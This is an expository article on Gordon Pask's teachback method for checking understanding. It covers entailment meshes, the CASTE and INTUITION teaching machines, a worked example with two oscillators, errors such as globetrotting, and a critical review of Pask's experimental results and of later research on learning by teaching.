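# Gordon Pask's teachback method for checking understanding

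## What Pask counted as understanding

Teachback is a procedure for checking whether a learner has understood a topic. The learner explains the topic to the teacher in a form not copied from the teaching, and then says how one could arrive at that explanation from other topics. They correct and repeat both accounts until they accept them. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask and his colleagues at System Research Ltd. developed the procedure between about 1969 and 1976 as part of conversation theory, Pask's wider account of learning.

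Pask (1928–1996) took a degree in natural science at Cambridge and later a doctorate in psychology at University College London. He worked in cybernetics, the study of information, feedback and purpose in animals and machines. In 1953 he founded System Research with Robin McKinnon-Wood, and he directed its research for thirty years. Its funders included the United States Air Force, the British Ministry of Defence and the Social Science Research Council. The company studied how people acquire skills, solve problems and learn in groups. *Andrew Gordon Speedie Pask*, a biography in the online MacTutor history of mathematics archive, traces the first ideas for conversation theory to a job on baggage handling at Heathrow airport. Pangaro (2017), in *Questions for Conversation Theory In One Hour*, points instead to the machines Pask built to explore human interaction. Bernard Scott and Dionysius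 Kallikourdis developed much of the theory with him. Glanville and Pak (2021), in *Quasi Entailment Mesh*, single out those two among the colleagues who devised the maps of subject matter on which the test depends.

A learner can recite a definition without grasping it, or pick the right option from a list for a bad reason or no reason. Pask's group set out to deal with this problem, which is familiar to any teacher. Pask thought better-controlled testing would not help much. In *Conversation Theory*, Pask (1976) argued that the classical psychological experiment, in which an isolated person responds to stimuli under fixed conditions, reveals less about conscious thinking the closer it comes to its own ideal. He thought that talking with learners about how they learn, while they learn, reveals far more. He acknowledged that the talk interferes with the learning, that the experimenter takes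 part in what is being studied and biases it, and that ordinary language is ambiguous. To limit these problems, he had an observer give the instructions and look on while a participant did the talking. The participant could be a person or a machine, such as CASTE, the computer-controlled installation in his laboratory. Some bias is unavoidable because the learner has agreed to a particular kind of conversation, but Pask thought this drawback no worse than those of a classical experiment.

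### From topic to understanding

For Pask, a topic is something to be learned within a subject. He took it to be a relation, such as the law governing an oscillator or the relation among a figure's points that makes it a circle. He defined a concept as a procedure that brings a topic about. Someone with a concept of a circle, in this sense, has a way to bring that relation about, whether by drawing a circle, picturing one or checking that a plate is one.

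Pask described a concept in 1975 as "a procedure for doing something, not a class", whereas concepts are usually thought of as descriptions stored in the mind. Manning (2021), who quotes the phrase in *What is conversation theory?*, reads Pask's definition as a rejection of John von Neumann's comparison between human memory and computer storage. Pask also disagreed with the artificial intelligence of his day on this point. In *Dandy of Cybernetics*, a 1996 obituary in The Guardian, Paul Pangaro wrote that AI presumed knowledge to be a commodity that one takes from the environment and stores, whereas Pask held that intelligence resides in interaction.

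A procedure that ran once and then vanished would be of little use to anybody, so something has to keep it in being. Pask called that something a memory and defined it as a concept that reconstructs a concept. If Conc(T) stands for the concept of a topic T, the two definitions are:

Conc(T) → T

Conc(Conc(T)) → Conc(T)

The arrow means "produces". Running the concept produces the topic, and running the memory produces the concept. Pask had theories of self-reproducing machines in mind here. On this account, a concept lasts because the learner can rebuild it. This leads to the prediction that people retain topics they have understood.

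Nobody can watch these procedures run inside a head. Pask's way round this was to have two participants share the work, so that parts of each cycle had to pass between them in the open, as talk or as action. Pask matched each inner process to something an observer could record:

| What goes on in the learner | What appears in talk | What appears in action |
|---|---|---|
| The concept runs | An example | A simple piece of behaviour |
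| The learner lists the steps of the concept | An explanation | Building a working model |
| The memory runs | A derivation | A learning strategy |

An ordinary test question requires the learner only to give an instance or solve a problem. A right answer shows the examiner that the learner has some procedure that produces right answers, but it might be the one the teacher had in mind, a lucky shortcut, or recall of last week's worksheet. An explanation is better evidence because it lists the steps of the procedure, and it counts as evidence of a concept. A derivation, which shows how the topic can be obtained from other topics, counts as evidence either of a memory or of the learner building the concept for the first time. Pask reserved the word "understanding" for the occasion when a learner supplies both an explanation and a derivation. Strictly, then, an understanding is a public event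 in a conversation, from which he inferred the learner's private ability to explain and rebuild the topic.

The two requirements belong to two levels of talk, which Scott later labelled "how" and "why". At the "how" level, people discuss how to recognise the topic, make it and keep it going. At the "why" level, they explain the topic in terms of other topics. A learner asked how to make a circle might say "fix one end of a string and walk the other end round it with the string tight". To explain why that works, the learner has to refer to constant distance.

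Teacher and learner must agree at both levels, and Pask did not assume that they did. Manning illustrates the danger with an example from the psychiatrist R. D. Laing and his colleagues. I may think my behaviour is cautious and assume you see it that way too, while you see it as cowardly. Similarly, a teacher and a learner can go through a whole lesson with each mistaken about what the other means by "circle". Comparing the explanation with the derivation can reveal the mismatch.

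Pask required a derivation involving other topics, as well as an explanation, because he held that concepts do not come one at a time. Manning, in a preprint that he has since corrected in places, compares this with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that having one concept means having many, since grasping a concept largely means knowing what follows from it and what it follows from. Pask's test does not depend on this comparison, but the comparison helps show why he asked for a derivation. If the connections are part of the concept, a learner who explains the circle fluently but cannot connect it to any other topic has an incomplete concept of it.

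None of the definitions mentions neurons. Pask wrote that a brain nearly always runs the procedures, but he allowed that several brains together, a person working with a machine, or some inanimate systems could also run them. He also treated his theory as neutral about which biological mechanism stores a memory.

### The map behind the test

To judge a derivation, a teacher needs to know which topics follow from which others. Pask's group recorded this in an entailment structure, a map of a subject in which the points are topics and the links are derivations.

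Pask's usual example has three topics: circle, compass and plane. A learner who knows what a drawing compass and a plane are can derive the circle by setting the compass point on the surface, keeping the legs at a fixed opening and swinging the pencil until its line closes. Pask also required that anyone who derives a topic T from P and Q be able to recover P and Q from the explanation of T. Given the circle and the plane, the learner should be able to work out the compass, as an instrument that holds one end still and the other at a constant distance from it. Given the circle and the compass, the learner should be able to work out the plane, as the flat surface that contains the pencil's whole path.

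The rule excludes explanations that leave out a topic's parts. "A circle is a perfectly round shape" is true, and many examiners would accept it, but nobody could derive the compass or the plane from it. The rule also makes it harder to pass by memorising the construction as a recipe, since the recipe runs in one direction. A learner could memorise the reverse directions too, and with three topics there are only three derivations to learn, so the rule offers modest protection on a map this small. On a large, densely linked map, this would take far more memorising.

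Glanville and Pak give the example with a different third topic. In their version, a circle comes from the rotation of a compass, rotation comes from a compass and a circle, and the compass comes from rotation and a circle. They call this property local cyclicity and explain that it requires more of the mapmaker than most diagrams of knowledge do. In the semantic networks used in AI, for example, one can draw a line from "compass" to "circle" without explaining the link. Pask wanted to know how the link works, so whatever makes it work must be added to the map as another topic, with its own derivations. He also required cyclicity across the full web of topics, which has no fixed beginning or end because one learner's goal may be another's starting point. Glanville and Pak reserve the name "entailment mesh" for this full web. They use "entailment structure" for a mesh that somebody has pruned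 for a particular purpose, with places to start and at least one topic to aim for.

Meeting these requirements is laborious. In 2009 a group of architects, artists and other designers in Belgium tried to map the idea of reflection in a workshop that Ranulph Glanville helped to run. They did not check large-scale cyclicity. To check local cyclicity, they asked only one question about each link: if B follows from A by explanation C, does A also follow from B, and by what explanation? Glanville and Pak called the result a "quasi" entailment mesh. They attributed its gaps partly to limited time and partly to the participants exploring the subject without being experts in it. Pask's backward rule seems to work best when somebody already knows the subject well enough to close all the loops.

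Glanville and Pak point out that the map's topics and derivations depend on the expert who describes them, as the two versions of the circle show. A mathematician might use neither version and introduce the circle as the set of points in a plane at a fixed distance from a centre. That mathematician's students would derive the circle from point, distance and plane. They might be stuck if somebody asked them to derive it from a compass, even if they knew more geometry than the person asking. Their failure would show a mismatch between their knowledge and one expert's account. Likewise, a learner who passes has understood the circle only as this map presents it. Pask accepted this point and built it into his theory, which he described as "explicitly relativistic". Every measurement in it is relative to a conversation, its participants and the part of the subject they have agreed to discuss.

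Pask was less comfortable about where the map comes from. An outsider usually draws it up before the conversation starts, and he called the objection that such a scheme is "arbitrarily imposed upon the conversation" both obvious and valid. He thought the objection could be partly answered, and cited work by Laurie Thomas and his associates with art students. The students discussed their own term projects, mostly pieces of sculpture. Shown three at a time, they named a property that set one apart from the other two, then rated all the objects on it. Student and experimenter then rated the objects on each other's properties and kept the properties that both used in a similar way. They shared the resulting scheme of description, which could change as they talked. Pask's own later systems also let people extend or alter the entailment structure as they worked. However, a fixed map makes learners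 easier to compare, which is a considerable advantage in a test.

### What Pask added to the clinical interview

Psychologists had been questioning learners in this spirit since the 1920s. Pask discussed at length the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and that of Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria in the Soviet Union. In the Russian school's "paired experiment", a learner and an experimenter sit in front of the same puzzle or mechanical gadget. The experimenter asks how it works and why, and includes some problems that the learner cannot solve. When the learner asks for help, the experimenter demonstrates something, points out a principle or suggests a change to the gadget. Because everything they say refers to the object or a possible version of it, a third person can check whether they really agree. Piaget used rods and water jars in much the same way when he asked children about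 length and volume.

The usual explanation for the rods and jars was that children cannot yet reason in the abstract. Pask suspected that adults also need something in common to point at, because without it they can mistakenly believe they agree. He found support in the work of Lev Landa, who taught older children and adolescents the logic of sentence grammar. Landa concluded that logic can only be taught as it applies to something, whether grammar, engineering or mathematics. The object on the table therefore need not be a physical gadget, but there has to be some medium in which an explanation can run and be seen to work or fail. In Pask's systems this medium is the modelling facility, an apparatus on which learners build a working model of the topic. The model counts as an explanation without words.

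It is hard to tell how much of this Pask took from earlier thinkers. He wrote that he had developed the theory independently, in deliberate isolation, and traced its precedents afterwards, but he also said that its likeness to the work of Piaget and Vygotsky had been evident from the start. Manning believes that the idea of a concept as a process originally came from Vygotsky.

Pask saw a shortcoming in the earlier interviews. A good interviewer drew on a large store of knowledge about the subject to follow the learner's answers, but that knowledge stayed in the interviewer's head. An observer saw only the parts that came out in conversation, and the learner could reach it only by asking. An entailment structure displays this knowledge so that interviewer, learner and observer can all point to it. Pask described teachback as a specialised form of the Piaget and Vygotsky interviews, with the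 added condition that the learner reach an understanding, in the full two-part sense, of every topic the conversation takes up. A Piagetian interviewer could note a muddled answer as an interesting fact about the child and go on to the next question, but in a teachback the muddle has to be cleared up. Pask believed this condition to be fundamental, but conceded that the belief "could be faulted".

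## How to carry out a teachback and decide whether it succeeded

### The steps in order

A tutor preparing a teachback first maps the subject as an entailment structure, which shows the topics and the derivations between them. Pask attached descriptions to each topic, such as whether it is real or abstract, to help the learner find it. He also attached a "behaviour graph", which sets out how to build a working model of the topic. The tutor can take demonstrations from this graph and later compare the learner's own model with it.

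The learner then explores the map and chooses a topic to aim for. In Pask's laboratory, pointing at a topic brought up slides with examples of it. Some learners gave the choice little thought and could say no more about their topic than "it's at the top" or "it's the next one up". Pask's group supplied many more examples, and learners then explored five to ten times as much, but some still could not describe what they had chosen. Pask therefore introduced a check he called aim validation. The learner sees four objects or situations, only one of which fits the topic's description. If the topic is real and structural, for example, the wrong options might be abstract, or not structural, or neither real nor structural. The learner divides their belief among the four, and the equipment calculates a score. A learner who scores above 0.8 may go ahead, and anyone else goes back to exploring. Multiple-choice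 questions test understanding poorly, but this one only checks that the learner knows roughly what the topic is before starting on it. A tutor without the equipment could ask the learner to sort a few examples.

Once the aim is settled, the learner picks a topic to work on straight away, either the aim itself or a topic below it on the map. They can ask for a demonstration first. Then they explain the topic, in words or by building a working model of it.

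The tutor has to reject an explanation that merely repeats a demonstration. Pask's mechanised systems recorded which demonstrations each learner had used, so that they could detect a copy. A human tutor needs to keep a similar list. The rule is easy to apply to an exact copy but harder when the learner makes one trivial change, such as using a different colour of counter, because the tutor then has to judge whether the change affects how the model works.

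The next step is to run the learner's model. If the explanation is spoken, the tutor can do this by following the learner's instructions literally and seeing where they lead. Pask compared the model to a computer program written by the learner. He counted it as correct if it ran and its behaviour satisfied the relation being learned, so a learner may put the parts together in a way the tutor had not thought of and still be right.

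If the result agrees with the accepted one, the learner has to give the derivation, saying how the topic follows from the topics immediately below it. They must have understood those topics too. Pask thought it essential that learners be allowed to start above the bottom of the map. A learner who already knows a more advanced topic can say so, explain it, state a path for deriving it and then explain the topics on that path.

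If both accounts pass, the tutor marks the topic as understood and the learner chooses another. If either fails, the tutor demonstrates again and the learner has another try. Because the cycle repeats until the learner succeeds, that mark is a poor measure of how hard the learner found the topic. The number of mistaken explanations and the amount of help the learner received are better measures, and Pask's group recorded both.

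### With a tutor or with a machine

In the human version, the tutor plays a neutral student, and the learner teaches them the topic. They speak what Pask called "a slightly stilted form of English", presumably because ordinary conversation does not distinguish explanations from derivations. His group often let people study freely, using material indexed by the map, before the teachback, which they tape-recorded.

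*Styles and Strategies of Learning* (Pask, 1976) describes how the group sorted what learners said on these tapes into falsehoods, inventions, requests for information, deductions, irrelevant statements and redundant statements. The group wanted to identify each person's way of learning, but the categories also help in judging a teachback, because an invention need not be a mistake. One student, who was learning to classify an imaginary species called the Gandlemuller, said that the gentle kinds were discovered first and that the aggressive kinds, found later, had fewer "mounds". The material mentioned neither gentleness nor the order of discovery, but these inventions helped to keep real differences between the animals distinct, so a tutor who accepted only what was in the material would have rejected an explanation that worked.

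Pask thought that people could not carry out a teachback over a large subject while following their instructions precisely and recording every exchange. This was one of his reasons for building machines to do it.

*Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory* (Tilak, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes three panels in CASTE, the laboratory installation. Learners used a communication console to show which topics they wanted to explore and a modelling facility to build their explanations. The third panel recorded how uncertain they were. A display above the panels showed the topics in the subject, and a green light came on at a topic once the learner had understood it. An observer monitored the machine.

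CASTE was too bulky and expensive for schools, so Pask's group built a portable version called INTUITION. Its map came as prewired boards with 30 to 35 topics on each. Learners inserted plugs to explore a topic, aim for it or start work on it, and lamps showed their progress. The most developed course taught probability, and learners used a modelling facility called STATLAB to set up statistical experiments. For a demonstration, they laid a card with instructions for building a model over STATLAB. A small computer checked their moves and gave them only the help they needed. Learners had to master a set of rules about plugs and lamps, which Pask admitted "seem burdensome". His group presented the system as a learning game. One computer could supervise a class of ten or eleven.

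Pask described a session on this equipment as a conversation between the student and the rules that the computer ran. In *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, he also wrote that the student "talks to himself" through the device, under its restrictions. His theory allowed one brain to contain two participants, as when somebody thinks a problem over or teaches themselves a subject. On this view, one participant proposes an explanation and the other questions it. The plugs, lamps and models let an observer follow some of this exchange.

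Pask wrote that CASTE secured understanding "unequivocally", and he was less sure of the human version. His claim about CASTE seems too strong, because the computer could compare a learner's work only with what an expert had already put into the map and the behaviour graphs. INTUITION also recorded the state of STATLAB to detect "crass misuse" of the checklist that learners worked through, so learners must have had some scope to cheat. But the machine applied the same rules to everybody and kept a complete record. Pask conceded that its conversations could seem "oddly stilted". He also believed that teachers could apply most of his findings without machinery, and that this would usually be more useful in practice.

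### A worked example with two oscillators

Suppose a learner has understood how a mass bounces on a spring. The next topic is an electrical circuit in which charge flows back and forth between a coil and a capacitor. The analogy is Pask's, and the numbers are only illustrative. If we ignore friction and resistance, the two systems obey equations of the same form:

m·x″ + k·x = 0

L·q″ + (1/C)·q = 0

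In the first equation, m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and x the displacement. In the second, L is the inductance of the coil, C the capacitance and q the charge. Comparing them term by term gives the correspondences that Pask lists, with "elasticity" as his word for stiffness:

| Mass on a spring | Electrical circuit |
|---|---|
| Mass: 0.5 kg | Inductance: 0.5 H |
| Elasticity: 200 N/m | Inverse capacitance: 1/0.005 F = 200 |
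| Friction: ignored | Resistance: ignored |

The spring oscillates at √(k/m) = √(200/0.5) = 20 radians per second. The circuit oscillates at √((1/C)/L), which is also √(200/0.5) = 20.

A learner who remembers that the systems are alike, but matches elasticity to capacitance itself, will calculate √(C/L) = √(0.005/0.5) = 0.1. At 0.1 radians per second, the circuit would take about a minute to complete a cycle, but when the learner builds and runs it, it completes about three cycles every second. The learner can see that something is wrong without being told, and the tutor can ask which correspondence led to the prediction.

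The tutor needs to choose the values carefully. With a capacitance of 1 farad, the learner's wrong formula would give the right answer, because 1 equals its own inverse. A second run with a different capacitor would expose the mistake, because a larger capacitance slows the circuit down, but this learner expects it to speed up.

A learner who makes a correct prediction still has to derive it. They might say that a coil resists changes in current much as a mass resists changes in velocity, and that a small capacitor pushes back harder against a given charge, as a stiff spring does against a given stretch. In the spirit of Pask's rule that derivations must also run backwards, the tutor could then give the frequency and the inductance and ask for the capacitance, which a learner who has only memorised "20 radians per second" cannot work out. The answer is 1/(20² × 0.5) = 0.005 F.

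### Errors the test should catch

The rule against copying helps the tutor detect a learner who parrots a demonstration, but not one who has memorised an explanation from a textbook the tutor has never seen. To detect that kind of memorisation, the tutor relies on the derivation, particularly on questions that start from an unexpected place on the map.

Pask was more interested in two errors that bright, hard-working students make, which he called globetrotting and improvidence. Globetrotting means misunderstanding a valid analogy or relying on an empty one. The learner who matched elasticity to capacitance was globetrotting because they misread a valid analogy.

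Pask illustrates an empty analogy with a student who compares termite nests to ant hills, and ant hills to cities. When the tutor asks what a city resembles, the student answers "an ant hill", which is circular. Asked what an ant hill is like, the student may do better and describe a social organisation of insects that signal to each other, mostly by chemicals, within the paths their architecture allows. The tutor should then ask how that organisation applies to a city. If the student cannot answer, or gets the facts wrong, the analogy is empty. A student who could answer, perhaps by comparing trails with traffic, would deserve to pass. The tutor should therefore judge the principle the student offers, and not reject a comparison just because it sounds fanciful.

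Improvidence is the failure to use a valid analogy or a common principle. Pask often saw students learn about electrical oscillators, accept that the same equations govern mechanical ones, and then learn mechanical oscillators almost from scratch. They could recite the shared formula but did not use it.

According to Pask, requiring an explanation prevents globetrotting, whereas requiring a derivation rules out total improvidence but otherwise only "inhibits" it. "Inhibits" seems the right word, because a student can derive the mechanical oscillator from mass and elasticity without mentioning a circuit. To catch this omission, the tutor has to make the analogy a separate topic on the map, as Pask did, and ask the student to explain it too.

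He tested these claims by relaxing the rules. In one condition, ten students had to answer six or eight multiple-choice questions on each topic instead of explaining it. The experimenters subjectively estimated that these students were globetrotting on about 8 per cent of their topics. Another ten answered the same kind of questions using a map from which the group had removed all the analogies, and the experimenters estimated, again subjectively, that they showed improvidence on about 12 per cent of their topics. The second condition is weak evidence about derivation, because the group removed the analogies that a derivation might have used and did not test dropping the derivation alone. The first condition is better evidence for Pask's view that explanation limits globetrotting.

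Some learners are more prone to one error than the other. Pask's group gave students a test on the history of an imaginary spy ring. Students who were good at grasping the overall picture tended to make more globetrotting errors (a correlation of 0.30), and those who were good at details and procedures tended to be improvident (0.26). These correlations are too weak to predict a particular student's errors, but a tutor could use them to choose which follow-up questions to try first.

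The tutor can also be at fault. A tutor who is supposed to play a neutral student may nod at the right moment, supply a missing step or put the answer into the question, or may get tired and accept correct answers without asking for the reasoning. Pask's control condition, ineffective teachback, deliberately reproduced this last fault. It looked like teachback but required only correct responses, so a casual onlooker might not notice the difference. Requiring an explanation and a derivation does not protect against a tutor who helps to produce them. The safeguard is a second person who listens to the recording and notes where each step came from. CASTE had an advantage here because it logged all the help it gave. Pask said that the bias in a CASTE conversation could be estimated afterwards, though not predicted beforehand.

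### The cost in time

Teachback takes much longer than an ordinary test. In the procedure Pask describes for free study followed by teachback, the experimenter stopped the study period after an hour to an hour and a half, by which time most students had settled into a steady way of working. In the experiments in *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, a session of study, teachback and tests took five or six hours, and each student spent 20 to 24 hours on the whole series. Students who learned probability on INTUITION needed 18 to 26 hours, not counting tests and interviews.

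Learners spend part of this time repeating themselves, because explaining an advanced topic involves explaining the simpler ones inside it again. For groups, Pask's computer divided the repeated parts among the members.

School timetables also caused difficulty, because a student could break off only when changing to a new aim. If the lesson ended before then, the researchers had to discard much or all of the record. Of the 56 students who had used INTUITION, Pask published summary results for only 11, all at one grammar school with a more flexible timetable.

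## How well teachback worked in Pask's experiments

Teachback takes a long time, so a teacher would want evidence that it does more than a quick quiz. Pask's group claimed that students learn more and remember the material better when they have to teach it back, and that a tutor can use the procedure to find out who has understood. One claim could be true without the other, since a tutor who kept correcting students might teach them a great deal and still misjudge how much they knew. The group's experiments bear mainly on the first claim.

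### Teachback compared with a dummy version

The main control was ineffective teachback, which resembled real teachback but required only correct answers. Students in both conditions talked to an experimenter about the subject, so conversation and attention alone cannot explain a difference in results.

Pask reports an early comparison in which students learned to classify imaginary animals, a subject nobody could know beforehand. Students who went through ineffective teachback averaged 16.1 out of 30 on a retention test. Those who went through the real procedure averaged more than nine points higher, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. However, each group had fewer than ten students.

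The group then ran a larger series with 62 students from two polytechnics, after rejecting the less than 10 per cent of the original sample who did not adopt any learning strategy. The students first studied one subject freely, and the experimenters used this session to classify them. "Comprehension learners" readily pick up the overall picture, while "operation learners" pick up rules and details. At intervals of about two weeks, the students returned to learn two more subjects from programmed texts, which teach in a fixed sequence of small steps. Each student did an effective teachback on one and an ineffective teachback on the other. The subjects were the imaginary Gandlemuller, the operon (a cluster of bacterial genes that switch on and off together) and a task in probabilistic inference.

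The experimenters tested students before and after each teachback. The table gives the later score as a percentage of the earlier one, averaged over each group:

| Students | After effective teachback | After ineffective teachback |
|---|---|---|
| 9 operation learners | 99.0 (Gandlemuller) | 38.0 (operon) |
| 7 comprehension learners | 101.1 (Gandlemuller) | 56.0 (operon) |
| 9 operation learners | 109.0 (operon) | 51.0 (Gandlemuller) |
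| 7 comprehension learners | 104.0 (operon) | 57.0 (Gandlemuller) |
| 9 operation learners | 84.1 (operon) | 47.9 (inference) |
| 7 comprehension learners | 98.7 (operon) | 71.0 (inference) |
| 8 operation learners | 103.5 (inference) | 40.1 (operon) |
| 6 comprehension learners | 116.0 (inference) | 62.0 (operon) |

A figure above 100 means that the later score was higher than the earlier one. For example, a student who got 20 marks before the teachback and 22 after it would have a figure of 110 per cent. This can happen because students go on learning during a teachback, as the experimenter corrects their mistakes and has them try again. The figures therefore do not measure memory alone. A student who learned a lot in the teachback and then forgot some of it could get the same figure as one who learned nothing and forgot nothing. The percentages also do not show the starting score, which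 limits how high they can go. A student who began with 90 marks out of 100 could reach 111 per cent at most, while one who began with 40 could reach 250.

The 62 students averaged about 101 per cent after effective teachback and 52 per cent after ineffective teachback. According to Pask, every student did better after the effective version. Differences in ability cannot explain the result, because each student was tested under both conditions. An easy subject cannot explain it either, because each subject appeared in both conditions and students did better after effective teachback in all three subjects.

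The tests are a bigger problem, because they included questions that required explanations. Students who had just done an effective teachback had practised explaining the material, and might have had a smaller advantage on a test of facts or new problems. The experimenters also had to know which standard they were applying, and could have been more thorough or encouraging during effective teachback. Every student did some kind of teachback, so it is unclear whether the ineffective kind was any better than none. Students might have forgotten half the material without it.

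Comprehension learners lost less than operation learners after ineffective teachback, averaging about 61 per cent against 44 per cent. Perhaps comprehension learners tend to work out how the facts fit together without being asked, in which case operation learners have more to gain from teachback.

### Learning probability on INTUITION and CASTE

Pask and his colleagues gave a written test to 11 students who had to explain each topic while using INTUITION. They also gave it to the two multiple-choice groups in which the researchers had estimated globetrotting and improvidence.

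| Condition | Students | Written test | Time per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation required | 11 | 96.5% | 9.3 minutes |
| Multiple choice, full map | 10 | 67.7% | 12.2 minutes |
| Multiple choice, no analogies | 10 | 67.0% | 12.8 minutes |

The two multiple-choice groups had almost the same average, so removing the analogies made little difference to test scores when students didn't have to explain. The students who explained also spent less time on each topic, which counts against the idea that they did better just because they studied longer. They became faster and made fewer mistakes in the second part of the course.

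But we would also expect abler students to be both faster and better. The 11 were the grammar-school students whose results Pask chose to summarise, and he does not describe assigning students to the three conditions at random. The multiple-choice scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 21 points with the full map and 17 without the analogies, against 4 for the students who explained. Some students evidently did well without having to explain. Pask thought these were mostly "versatile" students, who are good at both the overall picture and the details and who try to understand a subject whether or not anyone makes them.

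The gap was larger still on CASTE, but that comparison is weaker evidence about teachback. Ten students who were free to learn probability theory as they liked averaged 52.2 per cent on a retention test. Eight who followed a fixed teaching strategy suited to their own way of learning averaged 61 per cent. Another ten averaged 96 per cent under what Pask called "uncertainty regulation", in which the machine learned about each student, recommended suitable procedures and kept the student's uncertainty within limits. These students differed from the free learners in the advice they received, the difficulty of what they tackled and how strictly they had to show understanding. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. Isolating the effect of teachback would have required a comparison group with the same advice and regulation but no demand for explanations and derivations.

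Pask's group also tried to teach the principles behind the machines in ordinary classrooms. Twenty-four students from two schools and a college of education skimmed extracts from writers including Jung and Schrödinger, then sat an examination that mostly asked for explanations. Over the next session or two, they learned what it means to understand a topic and how to recognise errors such as globetrotting. Their average score rose on a second examination, which used new extracts, though eight had scored well from the start and three did worse the second time. A dozen paid volunteers who studied the training texts but received no training did not improve. This pilot suggests that some of teachback's benefit might come from students knowing the standard for understanding and applying it to themselves, which would take much less work than giving each of them a teachback.

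### Holists, serialists and matched teaching

The fixed strategy on CASTE reflected Pask's further claim that teaching works far better when it matches how a student learns. When his systems required understanding of every topic, students used two kinds of strategy. Holists worked on many topics at once while working towards a target topic. Serialists worked on one at a time and moved on only when they were certain of it. A serialist learning about the imaginary animals might ask whether Gandlers have "sprongs", while a holist might ask whether more kinds of Gandler than Plonger have "mounds". Comprehension learners tended to become holists, and operation learners serialists.

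The polytechnic series also tested this claim. The group wrote holist and serialist versions of programmed texts, and gave each student one text that matched their style and one that did not. Average scores on the retention tests were at least 90 per cent after matched texts and between 33 and 47 per cent after mismatched ones. Both holists and serialists did better with matched texts, so the difference was not due to one version being better written. Pask concluded that mismatched teaching "completely disrupts" learning. He also noticed that some students chose a strategy they could not use well, usually a serialist one, because they felt they ought to. He blamed this partly on examinations that reward recalling things in order.

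The large effects Pask reported need independent confirmation. Barbour (1993), in *Learning Strategies*, tested Pask's theory with the BBC Domesday System, a computerised library of maps and pictures. He gave students a questionnaire about how they preferred to learn, recorded how they worked, and had them make slideshows to teach the material back. Students differed in both their preferences and their behaviour, but the two barely correlated, so a teacher who used such a questionnaire to choose a text for each student would often choose badly. Barbour accepted that people learn in different ways, but argued on theoretical grounds that the claim that they learn better from material matched to their style was undecidable. He did not test whether teachback improves learning.

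Later reviewers have been sceptical of learning styles in general, though few have looked closely at Pask's. Coffield, Moseley and colleagues (2004), in *Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning*, identified 71 models of learning style and found very few robust studies of their effect on teaching. They examined 13 of the models in detail, but not Pask's. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies of matching teaching to the sense through which students prefer to learn, such as sight or hearing. Students did better with matched teaching, by 0.31 standard deviations on average. If different students really needed different teaching, matching should benefit at least two styles, but it did so for only 26 per cent of the outcomes. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also judged the studies to be of low quality. These findings do not refute Pask, whose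 styles concern the order and breadth of study, and whose own results did show a benefit for more than one style. But they make his enormous effects seem less likely to hold up elsewhere.

In the polytechnic series, Pask's group alternated matched and mismatched texts across the two kinds of teachback, so that neither kind had better-taught students. The case for teachback therefore does not depend on matching.

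### Independent research on explaining and teaching

Other researchers have rarely tested teachback directly. In *A quantitative examination of two different teaching paradigms*, Baron and Baron (2015) describe a pilot they ran at a South African pre-school that one of them co-owned. They split 32 children aged four to six into two groups by alternating names on an alphabetical list. Both groups had a lesson on African wild animals, but only one taught parts of it back and was corrected. Those children answered an average of 5.56 out of 10 questions correctly, compared with 3.81 in the other group, and the gap was just as large the next day.

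The pilot does not isolate the effect of teachback either. The children in the teachback group had a teacher newly trained in cybernetic ideas, helped choose the order of the lesson and had six extra minutes. The teachers who marked the answers had been present at the lessons, so they knew which children had done teachback. Most of the questions seem to have been about facts, such as which animal has the best sense of smell, so teaching back may have helped with something other than explanation, unlike in Pask's result.

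Researchers have studied explaining material to oneself and teaching it to others far more than teachback. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists results by type of prompt from a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, which statistically combined many studies of prompting students to explain material to themselves. Open questions improved learning by 0.56 standard deviations across 36 studies, and multiple-choice prompts by 0.24. The difference is in the same direction as Pask's INTUITION result, but only two studies used multiple choice. Prompts to justify something for another person had an effect of 0.43, no larger than that of many other prompts, so an audience may matter less than Pask's emphasis on conversation suggests.

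These gains are much smaller than Pask's. On INTUITION, the students who explained scored about two standard deviations higher than those who used the same map but answered multiple-choice questions. Part of the difference could be real, because teachback includes correction and repetition until the student succeeds, while many experiments on explaining do not. Small, selected groups and tests that resembled the training probably also explain some of it.

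The results for teaching others are mixed. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* describes growing evidence that students learn effectively even by making a video or writing an explanation for a fictitious student, with some exceptions. But Ribosa and Duran combined 23 studies of students who created teaching materials and found an average advantage of only 0.17 standard deviations. Some comparison groups were doing other useful things, such as practising recall. *Learning by creating teaching materials* urges great caution about this figure, partly because of how Ribosa and Duran chose studies.

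In two dissertation experiments, Bratton found no significant difference between students who taught the material to another person and students who studied it twice. This is a demanding comparison because both groups went over the material again. *Do active learning techniques promote higher academic performance* reports a mixed result from an online anatomy course. Graduate students scored higher on the content they taught than on the content they heard from their peers, but the groups who used active learning did no better overall than the control group. Teaching one part of a course may improve learning of that part with little effect on the rest.

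Fiorella (2023), in *Learning by teaching*, divides teaching into preparing to teach, explaining and interacting with the learner. Pask's dummy version of teachback kept some of the interaction but didn't require an explanation, so his results suggest that the benefit comes from explaining. But explaining also makes students recall the material, which is itself good practice, and students in a real teachback probably recalled more, and more often, than students who gave short answers. *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, the benefit came from recalling material while preparing to teach, while in the other it came from talking to the learner face to face, and preparation made no difference.

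Some evidence suggests that a live listener helps. *Interactivity* describes an experiment in which students who explained material to a partner did better on new problems than students who explained it to themselves. Four- and five-year-olds who explained the right answers to their mothers also did better than those who explained them to themselves. In a teachback, the listener also asks for what is missing and rejects what does not work, so it seems reasonable to expect at least as much benefit. A fair test would give another group the same amount of recall practice and correction without asking for explanations or derivations.

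### Whether teachback detects understanding

The INTUITION results offer some evidence for the second claim. Students in the multiple-choice groups had to answer the questions on each topic correctly, but later lost about a third of the marks on the written test. Students who passed by explaining lost only 3.5 per cent. Passing by explaining was therefore a better sign of how a student would do later. But the lessons also differed between the groups, so the students who explained may have done better because explaining taught them more, rather than because it tested their knowledge better.

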